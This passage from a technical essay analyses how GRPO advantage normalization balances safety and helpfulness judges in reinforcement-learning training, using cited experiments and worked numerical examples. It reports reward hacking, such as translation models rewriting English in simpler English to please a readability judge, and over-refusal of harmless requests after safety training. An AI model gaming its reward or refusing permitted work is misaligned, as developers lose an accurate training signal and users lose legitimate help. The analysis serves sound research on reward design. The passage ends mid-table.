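These are shares of advantage size, and the groups' shares of the gradient can differ. If all eight refusals open with the same sentence, the gradients for those tokens are identical, and because the advantages sum to zero, the weighted gradients cancel (exactly, if every token has equal weight). Tokens the model already assigns a probability near 1 also have small gradients. A model that refuses in nearly fixed wording may therefore get much less than a quarter of its update from the all-safe group. In the break-in group, the harmful answer probably diverges from the refusals in its first words, so less cancels.

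### When violations are rare

If a model gives a harmful answer 2 percent of the time, about 85 percent of its groups of eight contain no violation, by the formula for silent groups. With a yes-or-no judge, the model then learns about safety only from the other 15 percent.

If the safety judge is a classifier that reports probabilities, the silent groups become jitter groups. If their σ is typically 0.01, as in the table, violation groups supply 85 percent of the judge's total advantage size when scores are only centred, and 15 percent when they are also divided by σ. Centring alone protects only partially, because violations become rarer as training succeeds. At a violation rate of 0.5 percent, jitter groups supply 42 percent of the total with centring alone and 96 percent with division.

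Dividing by the standard deviation also keeps the safety prompts at full weight however safe the model becomes. With centring only, their weight shrinks as their scores converge, and the helpfulness prompts account for more of the update.

A threshold can remove most of the jitter in the scores before either method is applied. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) scored answers to harmful prompts with OpenAI's moderation classifier, which rates the harm in several categories. An answer got a score of 1 if its highest rating was below 0.1, and 1 minus that rating otherwise. They introduced the threshold to give the model more freedom to explore, but it also gives the same score to every answer in a group when all of them are clearly safe, so their advantages are zero.

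However, the threshold creates a jump in the scores. If seven answers fall below it and the eighth has a harm rating of 0.11, the scores are seven 1s and a 0.89. Per-prompt scaling then gives the eighth answer an advantage of −2.65, the same as it would give a blatant violation. Centring alone gives it about −0.10, compared with −0.875 for a blatant violation.

### What a model may learn from jitter

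A classifier with small but consistent biases is a bigger concern than random jitter, which partly cancels over many steps. For example, it might give 0.99 to a curt "I can't help with that" and 0.97 to a refusal that explains the reason and suggests somewhere to get help. In a group with four of each, σ is 0.01, so the advantages after division are +1 and −1. Training then favours the curt refusals as strongly as it favours right answers over wrong ones in an evenly split group of maths answers.

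Over thousands of prompts, this could make refusals blunter or fill them with phrases the classifier happens to score highly. That is an inference from the arithmetic, and no published experiment seems to have tested it with a safety classifier and a language model.

The nearest evidence comes from image generation. *GARDO* (2025) reports that removing the division by σ reduced reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's flaws. The images did better on measures not used in training, while the training score stayed high and rose almost as fast. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) links reward hacking to the factor 1/σ, which can greatly overstate an advantage when σ is small. It suggests remedies including dropping low-variance prompts and using reward models that discriminate better. These results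 make the concern about refusals plausible, but safety classifiers have different flaws from image judges, so the results don't show how large the effect would be.

A rise in refusals is also weak evidence against dividing by the standard deviation, because safety training can cause it in simpler ways. When Kim and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, the score quickly levelled off, the answers became much shorter, and the model began refusing harmless requests. A flat refusal passes a safety judge on every harmful prompt, so the reward didn't favor any other response. If that run already used the 0.1 threshold, jitter in the scores of clearly safe answers can't have caused the refusals.

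*SafeDiffusion-R1* (2026) describes a similar collapse in an image model, again with a judge that could not reward usefulness. When trained only with a penalty for images that resembled descriptions of nudity, the model reached its lowest unsafe score by producing degenerate images that matched no prompt.

### Collisions and comfort in a driving planner

The most direct test of the division where safety competes with other aims comes from autonomous driving. Tang and colleagues first trained a planner, Plan-R1, to imitate recorded human driving, and then improved it with GRPO in groups of four planned trajectories. They used a single scoring rule instead of two judges. A trajectory's score at each moment is

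R = S × C

where S is 0 if the car collides or leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise. C is a weighted average, from 0 to 1, of four terms: time to collision (weight 5), comfort (2), keeping to the speed limit (2) and progress along the route (1). A violation therefore wipes out the score, however comfortable the ride.

After the imitation stage, nearly 80 percent of groups contained no violation. Scores within these groups differed only in C, often because of small differences in comfort or other secondary aims. Dividing by σ enlarged these differences, producing advantages as large as those from collisions and sometimes larger. As a result, safety no longer had priority across groups, although the scoring rule still put it first within each group.

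Tang and colleagues replaced σ with a fixed constant of 0.1 and called the method Variance-Decoupled GRPO. Dividing by the same constant for every group weights the groups in the same proportions as centring only. The table shows their results on nuPlan, a driving benchmark scored out of 100.

| | Imitation only | GRPO with the division | Centring with a fixed constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, other cars follow recordings | 85.61 | 88.65 | 91.23 |
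| Overall, other cars react | 82.81 | 88.35 | 90.04 |
| Avoiding collisions | 94.83 | 93.87 | 97.32 |
| Time to collision | 90.04 | 91.57 | 95.02 |
| Staying in the drivable area | 94.64 | 96.93 | 97.32 |
| Keeping to the speed limit | 96.57 | 99.65 | 99.45 |
| Comfort | 99.62 | 99.62 | 99.62 |
| Progress | 91.64 | 94.11 | 91.94 |

GRPO with the division improved progress and speed compliance but made collision avoidance slightly worse. Compared with GRPO, the fixed constant raised collision avoidance by 3.45 points but lowered progress by 2.17 points. It also cut the share of training groups with a violation from 6.7 to 4.7 percent.

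The pattern fits the explanation, though not perfectly. The comfort score was the same under all three methods, so the division seems to have favoured progress and speed more than comfort. The figures also come without margins of error, so the drop of about one point in collision avoidance could be due to chance.

The changed balance between groups is a better explanation for the result than the larger scores. Dividing by a constant of 0.1 multiplies every centred score by ten, which also strengthens training relative to the penalty for drifting from the imitation model. That could have confounded the comparison, but performance was stable for constants from 0.0001 to 0.1.

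### Why the driving result can reverse

The remedy works because violations cause the largest spread in Plan-R1's scores. Tang and colleagues prove this under stated assumptions. Let α be the fraction of scores that a violation sets to zero. The variance of a group with violations is then

Var(R) = (1 − α) Var(C) + α(1 − α) E[C]²

where E[C] is the average of C. This is larger than Var(C), the variance of a safe group, whenever Var(C) < (1 − α) E[C]². The condition holds easily in their setting, where they assume that α is below 0.3 and measured an average C above 0.8. If α is 0.1 and C averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the group with violations has a σ of 0.27, more than five times that of a safe group. Per-prompt scaling removes this advantage.

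With routed judges, violations don't necessarily cause the largest spread, so whether dividing by σ raises or lowers their share of the total can depend on the units each judge uses. In the four-group batch, the wedding speeches have six times the σ of the break-in group, so the division increases the violation's share, which is 13 percent with centring alone. If the helpfulness model used a scale one-twentieth as wide, its two groups would have σ values of 0.1 and 0.01. The violation's share would then be 73 percent with centring alone, and the division would reduce it to 25 percent.

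*SafeDiffusion-R1* argues that without the division by the standard deviation, unsafe prompts would dominate the gradient and cause over-correction. Tang and colleagues want collisions to dominate in this way. In support, *SafeDiffusion-R1* cites the level of the scores, which is about 0.25 to 0.30 for benign prompts and below 0.08 for images that match explicit content. But subtracting the group mean already removes differences in level, so unsafe prompts would dominate only if their scores varied more within each group.

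*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) supports using a fixed constant instead of dividing by σ for language models with graded scores. Subtracting the mean and multiplying by 6 led to faster improvement and higher peak scores than dividing by σ. But in a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, multiplying by 6 gives an advantage size of about 2.4, compared with 1 when dividing by σ, so larger updates may explain part of the faster improvement. The test also had no separate safety judge.

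### DeepSeek-R1's last training stage

DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model used earlier as an example of routed judges, used per-prompt scaling throughout. Its last reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* reports that this stage used general prompts and their reward models only in the final 400. DeepSeek had found that longer training against these reward models could lead to reward hacking.

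The general prompts consisted of 66,000 questions for helpfulness and 12,000 for harmlessness. The helpfulness model scored only the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning, while the safety model scored the reasoning as well.

Under per-prompt scaling, the balance between the judges depends mostly on how many prompts each one scores. If DeepSeek sampled safety and helpfulness prompts in proportion to their numbers, safety prompts supplied about 15 percent of the total advantage magnitude from general prompts.

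The scores for general prompts also included a format score and the share of words in the intended language. Suppose a group contains only safe answers whose safety scores differ by at most 0.01, but the language share varies from 0.95 to 1. Language then accounts for most of σ, and a prompt that DeepSeek chose to teach safety mainly trains the model to avoid mixing languages. The report doesn't give the spread of either judge's scores or compare divisors, so we don't know whether this happened often.

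### Later runs with language models

Several later projects have assigned safety and helpfulness judges to different prompts in a similar way. They varied the prompts, scores and other parts of the method, but none seems to have compared dividing by σ with centring only.

Kim and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. For harmless prompts, they used a general reward model and passed its score r through a *sigmoid*, 1/(1 + e^−r), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. They varied the share of harmful prompts from 10 to 90 percent. A higher share made the model safer, but also made it refuse more often and reason more briefly. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful reduced refusals without making the model less safe. Changing the mix of prompts is thus an effective way to set priorities, as the arithmetic of per-prompt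 scaling would suggest.

*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) adapted this dataset to train models whose safety would survive later fine-tuning. It is the clearest example of using routed judges without dividing by the group's standard deviation. Responses to 1,000 harmful prompts were scored as 1 minus the average of two harm ratings. Responses to 1,000 harmless prompts were scored by a reward model, whose output was passed through a sigmoid. The researchers subtracted the group mean and relied on the shared range of 0 to 1 to keep both judges relevant.

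The spreads can still differ, because the sigmoid is steep near zero and almost flat for high scores. Suppose that in each helpfulness group of the four-group batch, half the answers score one σ above the group's mean and half score one σ below. With centring only, the sigmoid raises the violation's share from 13 to 43 percent if both means are 0, and to 69 percent if both are 3. The balance between safety and helpfulness would then depend on where the reward model's scores lie, which can change during training.

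The same experiment shows a drawback of not dividing by the standard deviation. The Qwen model started with higher scores and less spread than the Mistral model, so its gradients were smaller and it needed more steps. It trained for three passes through the data instead of two, with a higher learning rate. Per-prompt scaling would have kept the advantages from shrinking, but it would also have amplified any noise in the scores.

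*Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the division by the standard deviation and studies prompts on which a model is nearly always unsafe. In a preliminary run with yes-or-no safety scores, half the groups of eight contained only unsafe answers, so their scores gave no training signal. If training includes a bonus for varied output, the bonus can then spread probability across different unsafe answers. The unsafe answers became more varied during training.

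Graded scores would give these groups a training signal, but it might not move the model towards safe answers. If eight harmful answers score between 0.02 and 0.06, dividing by the standard deviation gives the least harmful ones positive advantages as large as those in a group with widely spread scores, even though they are still harmful. Subtracting the mean without dividing would leave the group with almost no influence on training. Neither method can reward a safe answer that the model never produced, so Chen and colleagues also trained the model directly on a safe example answer for each harmful prompt.

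The full method, Beacon, scores harmful prompts for safety alone. On harmless prompts, an answer gets the lower of its safety score and the average of its safety, usefulness and honesty scores. A refusal therefore can't earn a high score just by being safe. Beacon also penalizes drift from the original model, but only on harmless prompts.

The table shows how often three of the models refused safe requests on the XSTest benchmark.

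| Model | Before training | GRPO | Beacon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.4% | 25.6% | 0.4% |

Since GRPO and Beacon both divide by σ, the division alone can't explain the jump to 25.6 percent. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, adding the prompt-specific scores and the drift penalty cut refusals from 14.4 to 1.2 percent. The comparison also covered three other methods meant to address vanishing advantages, and all three had slightly higher average safety error than GRPO. It did not include centring without dividing by σ.

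Other runs use a form of score that limits jitter. *AlphaAlign* (2025) uses a safety score that checks whether the model refuses malicious requests and answers benign ones, and a separate helpfulness score that applies only to benign prompts. Correct refusals of malicious requests therefore get the same score, so dividing by the standard deviation has no small differences between them to enlarge.

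*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) used one language model to judge responses to all prompts on a five-point scale. The model scored responses to safety prompts for safety and helpfulness, and responses to general prompts for task performance. If it gives only whole-number scores, the smallest nonzero σ in a group of eight is 0.331 and the largest is 2, so dividing by σ can change the relative weights of two groups by a factor of at most about six. In the four-group batch, the jitter has a σ of 0.01 and the speeches have a σ of 2.0, so the factor is 200.

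## Safety and helpfulness judges that score the same answer

Under routing, no group contains both safety and helpfulness scores. When both judges score every answer, the training program has to combine their scores. It can add the scores, then centre the total and divide it by the group's standard deviation (sum-then-normalize), as standard GRPO does. Or it can centre and divide each judge's scores separately, then add the results (normalize-then-sum). The choice can determine whether training makes an unsafe answer more likely.

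### One unsafe answer among eight

Suppose a user asks how to get rid of a wasps' nest. Four of the eight answers give usable instructions and score 2 for helpfulness. The other four are too vague to use and score 0. One of the usable answers recommends petrol and a match, so the safety judge gives it 0 and gives the other seven answers 1.

| Answers | Helpfulness | Safety | Total | Sum-then-normalize | Centring only | Normalize-then-sum |
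|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three helpful and safe | 2 | 1 | 3 | +1.21 | +1.125 | +1.38 |
| One helpful but unsafe | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.13 | +0.125 | −1.65 |
| Four vague but safe | 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.94 | −0.875 | −0.62 |

The mean total is 1.875, so the petrol answer is slightly above average. Sum-then-normalize gives it an advantage of +0.13, so training makes the answer more likely. Centring without dividing by the standard deviation has the same problem, because dividing by a positive number can't change the advantage's sign.

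With normalize-then-sum, the petrol answer gets +1 for helpfulness, where the mean and σ are both 1. Its safety score, the only low one in the group, normalizes to −2.65. The sum is −1.65, the lowest advantage of the eight.

A larger weight on the raw safety score also works. With a weight of w, the petrol answer's centred total is 1 − (7/8)w, which is negative when w exceeds 8/7. The petrol answer ranks below the vague ones only when w exceeds 2. In this group, normalize-then-sum gives the judges the same relative weighting as w ≈ 3.02.

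A fixed raw weight is a problem because the right value depends on the prompt. If the usable answers had scored 6 for helpfulness instead of 2, the sign would flip only at a weight above 24/7, or about 3.4. Normalize-then-sum would still give −1.65, because the helpfulness σ would also have tripled.

### How a judge's spread changes its weight

Let w₁ and w₂ be the weights the developer sets, σ₁ and σ₂ the standard deviations of the two judges' scores in the group, and σ that of the weighted total. If z₁ and z₂ are an answer's normalized scores from each judge, sum-then-normalize gives

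A = (w₁σ₁/σ) z₁ + (w₂σ₂/σ) z₂

Each judge's effective weight is therefore its set weight times its own σ, divided by the σ of the total. In the wasp example, the effective weights are 1.08 for helpfulness and 0.36 for safety, even though the set weights are equal. Centring without scaling gives 1 and 0.33, the same ratio. Under normalize-then-sum, the effective weights are the set weights.

Ichihara and colleagues prove a matching result: in large groups with uncorrelated judges, the correlation between a judge's scores and the advantages is σ₁/σ for the first judge and σ₂/σ for the second. If the two standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98. Their method, MO-GRPO, uses normalize-then-sum, which brings both correlations to 0.71. They also show that centring the scores without scaling them leaves the original imbalance in place.

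The first MO-GRPO experiment simulated a choice among 50 options with three scores whose noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and centring alone improved the two less noisy scores slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO improved all three. The score with the widest spread was also the least reliable here, so scaling it down was bound to help.

The translation experiments are more realistic. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and another for readability. GPT-4o-mini compared the translations with those of the original model. The centring-only runs kept GRPO's length normalization, so they differed from GRPO only in not dividing by the per-prompt standard deviation.

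| Method | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Centring only | 0.63 | 0.77 | 42.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores, so GRPO favored readability over accuracy. In one case, the model rewrote an English sentence in simpler English instead of translating it, and the readability judge scored the result at 0.99. The same thing happened with Chinese, where 69 percent of GRPO's outputs and 71 percent of the centring-only outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 15 percent for the original model and 6 percent for MO-GRPO.

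Most of this difference disappeared when Ichihara and colleagues repaired the judge by adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language. GRPO's share of non-Chinese output fell to 1.2 percent, and its win rate rose from 33.2 to 71.5 percent, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0. Normalizing each judge separately therefore helped mainly when the score was badly designed.

*Two is better than one* also found that a score with a wide spread can dominate training. It trained models on two scores that need no correct answers, one for agreement among the model's answers and one for the model's confidence. When the researchers combined the scores before normalizing, confidence dominated the gradient by roughly a factor of ten and accuracy fell. Normalizing them separately delayed the decline, but training still degenerated around step 240 unless they added a further constraint on the updates.

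### When the two judges cancel out

Normalize-then-sum protects most strongly against violations that are rare within their group. The table shows how the unsafe answers' advantage changes as more of the four helpful answers become unsafe.

| Unsafe answers among the four helpful ones | Sum-then-normalize | Normalize-then-sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.13 | −1.65 |
| 2 | +0.30 | −0.73 |
| 3 | +0.54 | −0.29 |
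| 4 | +1.00 | 0 |

In the last row, every helpful answer is unsafe and every vague answer is safe. The judges' normalized scores are exact opposites, so all eight advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. This could easily happen with a harmful request if the helpfulness judge rewards compliance. Any weight above 1 on the normalized safety scores would favour the safe answers.

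*GDPO*, which also uses normalize-then-sum, overlooks this case in an example where it argues that separate normalization would produce nonzero advantages and GRPO would produce none. Three answers score 1, 1 and 0 with one judge and 0, 0 and 1 with the other, so all three totals are 1. Each judge's normalized scores are nonzero, but the two scores for each answer are opposites and add up to zero.

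Ichihara and colleagues saw a similar result when they trained models to follow instructions. One judge tended to score long answers higher, and the other rewarded answers close to a reference length. For Llama, GRPO raised the first score from 5.26 to 5.56 and lowered the second from 0.42 to 0.37. MO-GRPO ended at 5.28 and 0.42, almost the same as before training. They call this the best behaviour when the aims conflict, but a developer might reasonably conclude that the training achieved nothing.

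In *GD²PO*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose discarding answers on which the judges disagree. Their strict rule drops any answer with a positive normalized score from one judge and a negative one from another. In the wasp example, that would drop the petrol answer along with the four vague ones, so training would no longer penalize the violation directly. A milder rule divides the absolute value of the summed normalized scores by the sum of their absolute values, and drops the answer if this ratio is below a threshold. The petrol answer's ratio is 1.65/3.65, or about 0.45, so a threshold below that would keep it.

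### What adding the scores first loses

*GDPO* argues more broadly that adding scores first gives different combinations of scores the same advantages. Removing the division by σ helps only slightly. With more answers or more judges, centring alone still produces far fewer distinct sets of advantages than normalizing each judge's scores separately. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) extends the point to graded scores for image captions, where adding the scores first gives all combinations with the same total the same training signal.

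I don't find this convincing as a general objection. If the total expresses what the developer wants, two answers with the same total should get the same advantage. Separate normalization also creates ties, such as the one between a helpful and a vague answer in the silent group above. Whether the answers are ordered correctly matters more, and the number of distinct values doesn't measure that.

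The experiments in *GDPO* provide stronger evidence. *GDPO* trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools, with a format score of 0 or 1 and a correctness score from −3 to 3. Its method normalizes the two scores separately, sums the resulting advantages, and then applies batch scaling to the sum. The table gives averages over five runs per training method.

| Method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
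|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

The 0 percent is surprising because dividing by σ doesn't change the balance between the two scores within a group, only the balance between groups. When four answers are equally correct and differ only in format, σ is at most 0.5, compared with up to 3 when correctness varies. The division gives both kinds of group equal weight, which puts more weight on format. It did the same in the Countdown experiments, but here the extra weight helped.

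*GDPO* also tested whether weights can set priorities between goals. It trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens. Staying within the limit is much easier than getting the answer right. Cutting the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers to AIME problems ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

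Normalize-then-sum penalizes rare violations heavily, which may explain part of this. Suppose half the answers in a group of 16 are right, and one of the right answers is the only one that is too long. Normalize-then-sum gives it +1 for correctness and −3.87 for length. With a length weight of 0.5, the total is −0.94, so training still discourages this right answer. With a weight of 0.25, the total is +0.03. But under sum-then-normalize, the total would turn positive once the weight fell below about 0.53, and GRPO's answers hardly changed at 0.5 either, so the difference in difficulty probably matters too.

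### Weights that change during training

A developer may prefer to set a target, such as a violation rate of at most 1 percent, and let the training program find the weight. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) combines GRPO with this approach. Each constraint has a *multiplier*, a weight that rises while the violation rate is above the target and falls while it is below. The multipliers and the weight on the main score always add up to 1.

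The paper's main theorem shows that raising a constraint's multiplier under sum-then-normalize strengthens that constraint's own term in the update and also changes the σ of the total. The size of the change in σ depends on how the constraint's violations vary with the total score. Since σ divides every term, the contributions of the main score and the other constraints change too. Separate normalization removes this second effect, so the terms compete only because their weights have a fixed sum.

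Girgis and colleagues say that the shared denominator alters the relative weight of the other terms. This is true across prompts but not within a group, where it divides all the terms equally. If the safety weight in the wasp example rises from 1 to 4, the σ of the total rises from 0.93 to 1.32, and the effective weight of helpfulness falls from 1.08 to 0.76. In a group whose answers are all equally safe, helpfulness keeps a weight of 1. Raising the safety weight therefore shifts the training signal for helpfulness towards prompts whose answers don't differ in safety.

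They tested both orders on a driving benchmark, using a 3-billion-parameter model that plans a car's path from images. The constraints were avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and driving in the right direction, each with a target of 99 percent compliance. The table shows the overall score, from 0 to 1, on real scenes and on harder synthetic ones.

| Weights | Real scenes, sum-then-normalize | Real scenes, normalize-then-sum | Synthetic scenes, sum-then-normalize | Synthetic scenes, normalize-then-sum |
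|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | 0.445 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.370 |
| Fixed, chosen from the starting model's behaviour | 0.463 | 0.623 | 0.350 | 0.385 |
| Adjusted during training | 0.743 | 0.774 | 0.436 | 0.516 |

Normalize-then-sum did better in every comparison. With fixed weights, however, both orders made the model worse than it was at the start, when it scored 0.651 and 0.444. Adjusting the weights mattered more than the order of normalization. With adjusted weights, normalize-then-sum raised compliance with the drivable area from 88.7 to 92.8 percent on real scenes, while the route-progress score fell from 0.868 to 0.796. Under sum-then-normalize, compliance did not reach its target even though the drivable-area multiplier rose almost to its maximum.

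The distortion can also strengthen a constraint, as a small simulation shows. An agent had to cross a grid while avoiding lava tiles and keeping its battery charged. Although the multipliers were small, sum-then-normalize pushed both kinds of violation close to zero early in training, well below the permitted 1 percent. The effective weights were larger than the multipliers and fluctuated widely. Adding the scores before normalizing therefore makes the strength of a constraint hard to predict.

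In the mathematics experiment, Girgis and colleagues rewarded short answers and treated correctness, format and whole-number answers as constraints. The table shows the share of correct answers on GSM8K.

| Model size | GDPO, fixed weights | Adjusted weights, sum-then-normalize | Adjusted weights, normalize-then-sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
| 3 billion parameters | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
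| 7 billion parameters | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

GDPO also normalizes each score separately, but on the largest model it scored 12 points lower than the adjusted weights. Its answers averaged 127 tokens, half as many as with the adjusted weights, so it seems to have given up accuracy for brevity. Separate normalization puts the scores on a common scale, but it doesn't account for the developer caring more about one of them. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in MO-GRPO and give safety and style as an example of two scores for which equal weights could be a problem.

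### When the safety score only jitters

The most serious objection to normalize-then-sum is that it again gives extra weight to low-variance scores, now separately for each judge. Suppose all eight answers about the wasps' nest are safe, and a graded safety judge gives each either 1.00 or 0.98, more or less at random. Two of the four helpful answers and two of the four vague ones get the higher score.

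| Answers | Sum-then-normalize | Normalize-then-sum |
|---|---|---|
| Two helpful, safety 1.00 | +1.01 | +2 |
| Two helpful, safety 0.98 | +0.99 | 0 |
| Two vague, safety 1.00 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Two vague, safety 0.98 | −1.01 | −2 |

The jitter has almost no effect when the judges' scores are summed and then normalized. Normalizing each judge's scores before summing gives the jitter as much weight as the real difference in helpfulness, so two helpful answers are not reinforced and two vague ones are not penalized.

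With normalize-then-sum, jitter in one judge's scores can cancel the other judge's correct scores. This is worse than the jitter problem under routing, where dividing by the standard deviation could give an uninformative prompt too much weight but never changed the order of the answers within a group.

This problem could also occur on most prompts, because groups with both safe and unsafe answers become rarer as a model's behaviour becomes more consistent, as Chen and colleagues show. A yes-or-no safety judge avoids the problem by giving every answer the same score when all are safe or all are unsafe, so only helpfulness affects their ranking. A graded judge needs a threshold, a minimum σ or a fixed scale to avoid it.

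Ichihara and colleagues tried a fixed scale in their translation experiment, estimating each score's mean and variance once on older data and using those values for every group. The model didn't exploit the readability score, and the results were only slightly worse than with MO-GRPO. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalizing within each group. A fixed scale would also keep jitter in the safety scores small, since the judge's σ would come from data that includes real violations. However, this approach requires an extra pass over the data, and they warn that training can become unstable when the statistics differ between domains.

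*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, offers some anecdotal support for the objection. It describes four variants of GDPO, none of which beat a simpler baseline. According to the logs, two failed because the training signal was diluted, another crashed or became unstable, and the last ran out of memory after about 213 steps without learning anything. It concludes that secondary scores should count only once an answer is correct. The runs changed more than the normalization, so they are weak evidence about the division itself.

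### Counting helpfulness only when the answer is safe

*Conditional scoring* applies the same idea to safety. An answer gets its helpfulness score only if it passes the safety judge. In the wasp example, the three helpful and safe answers still total 3 each and the vague ones 1 each, but the petrol answer now totals 0. After subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the petrol answer's advantage is −1.46.

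Under conditional scoring, an unsafe answer always has the lowest score in its group, so its advantage can't be positive. If two, three or all four of the helpful answers are unsafe, the unsafe answers' advantages are −1.15, −0.94 and −1.00 respectively. The sign is right with or without division by the standard deviation, and the developer doesn't have to find a weight that suits every prompt. Conditional scoring is therefore a more dependable way to put safety first than either order of normalization.

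Some versions multiply the scores instead of adding them. The petrol answer and the vague answers would then each score 0, so training would discourage useless and dangerous answers equally. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses a score of this general kind, in which unsafe content earns nothing however helpful it is. Its helpfulness judge also gives credit for indirect help, such as a safe alternative, so a model that can't safely comply can still earn a high score and has a better option than a flat refusal.

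*GDPO* tested conditional scoring on its maths problems by counting the length score only for correct answers. On AIME, accuracy rose from 50.2 to 53.3 percent with GRPO and from 53.1 to 57.7 percent with GDPO. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2.1 to 29.2 percent with GRPO and from 0.2 to 12.3 percent with GDPO. With conditional scoring, lowering the weight on length steadily loosened the limit, as intended.

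The result only partly applies to safety. In the maths experiment, the model earned the easier points only if it solved the problem, which was the harder goal. When safety is the condition for earning helpfulness points, the condition is often the easier goal, because a model can meet it by refusing everything. Conditional scoring prevents helpfulness from offsetting a safety violation, but keeping the model useful still requires a good helpfulness judge and enough harmless prompts.

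A strict condition can also leave training without a signal, because when every answer in a group fails it, they all score zero. Girgis and colleagues tried a driving score that any serious violation reduced to zero, and the model's performance fell from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes and from 0.444 to 0.381 on synthetic ones. A similar score worked for Plan-R1, perhaps because that planner started with far fewer violations.

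*SaFeR-ToolKit* (2026), which trains models to handle unsafe requests involving images, keeps some signal in groups where every answer falls below the safety threshold. An answer below the threshold gets 0.2 times its safety score, and helpfulness counts only above the threshold. But in these groups, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.2, so training reinforces the least unsafe answers at full strength, as it does with other graded safety scores.

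Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, look for something between adding scores and a strict condition. They use the term *advantage priority inversion* for cases like the petrol answer, where a secondary score reverses the verdict of the primary one. Their method normalizes both judges' scores and adds them when their signs agree. When the signs differ, it uses

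A = A₁ × [1 − tanh(α|A₂|/|A₁|)]

where A₁ is the primary advantage, A₂ the secondary one and α the secondary weight. (A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) The bracket lies between 0 and 1, so the secondary judge can weaken the primary verdict but not reverse it. With safety as the primary judge and α = 1, the petrol answer gets −1.69 before a final round of centring and dividing. The method also breaks the tie in the silent group, in favour of the safe answers.

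Giving one judge strict priority makes training sensitive to jitter in that judge's scores. In the group of eight safe answers, a helpful answer with a safety score of 0.98 would get −0.24, and a vague one with a score of 1.00 would get +0.24. Training would then favor the vague answer because of a meaningless difference in safety. Strict priority is sensible only if the judge's small score differences are real, or if a threshold removes them first. With a threshold, however, an answer that lands just below it by chance loses all its credit for helpfulness.

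### Tests with safety and helpfulness judges

Most of these experiments used scores for format, length or driving. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison using real safety and helpfulness judges. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, and tested it on three collections of prompts. The table lists usefulness first, then harmlessness, and higher scores are better.

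| Method | Alpaca | HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, scores added | 3.03 / 3.49 | 3.03 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GRPO, scores multiplied | 3.02 / 3.48 | 3.02 / 4.03 | 4.79 / 6.34 |
| GDPO | 2.95 / 3.44 | 3.03 / 4.02 | 4.79 / 6.33 |

The three methods are nearly tied. That may be because ordinary instructions seldom lead a model to give helpful but unsafe answers, so the judges' scores rarely conflicted during training. Liang and colleagues also describe GDPO's second division as happening within each group, whereas the original divides across the batch. Their method, which learns a separate policy for each judge and mixes the policies when generating text, scored higher on all six measures.

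*GD²PO* reports better results than both GRPO and GDPO on helpfulness and safety. Because the method filters out conflicting answers and gives less weight to prompts with many conflicts, these results don't show which order of normalization is better.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) tested adding a helpfulness score to safety training. With a graded safety judge alone, Llama's rate of harmful answers on the HarmBench attack test fell to 4.0 and 15.3 percent in two runs, but every saved version of the model lost to the original on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. Adding the helpfulness score on harmless and general prompts raised Llama's win rate against the original to 59.4 and 53.2 percent. Across Llama and Qwen, the rate of harmful answers stayed at or below its earlier level in three of four runs, although Qwen remained less helpful than before training.

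The same experiments complicate the advice to use a yes-or-no safety judge. Converting the judge's probabilities into yes-or-no scores weakened the safety gains, so the threshold evidently removed some small differences that were useful.

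## Other choices of denominator

Dividing by each prompt's own σ puts judges on a common scale, but it also gives extra weight to prompts whose answers get nearly the same score. Other divisors can separate these effects. Divisors can be compared by whether they keep the judge with the widest scale from dominating, and whether a given difference in one judge's scores counts the same on every prompt.

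The table shows each group's share of the total advantage size under five divisors. The four groups are from the earlier batch and have σ values of 2.0, 0.2, 0.331 and 0.01.

| Divisor | Wedding speeches (helpfulness) | Capital of Australia (helpfulness) | Break-in, one violation (safety) | Forged prescription, all safe (safety) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
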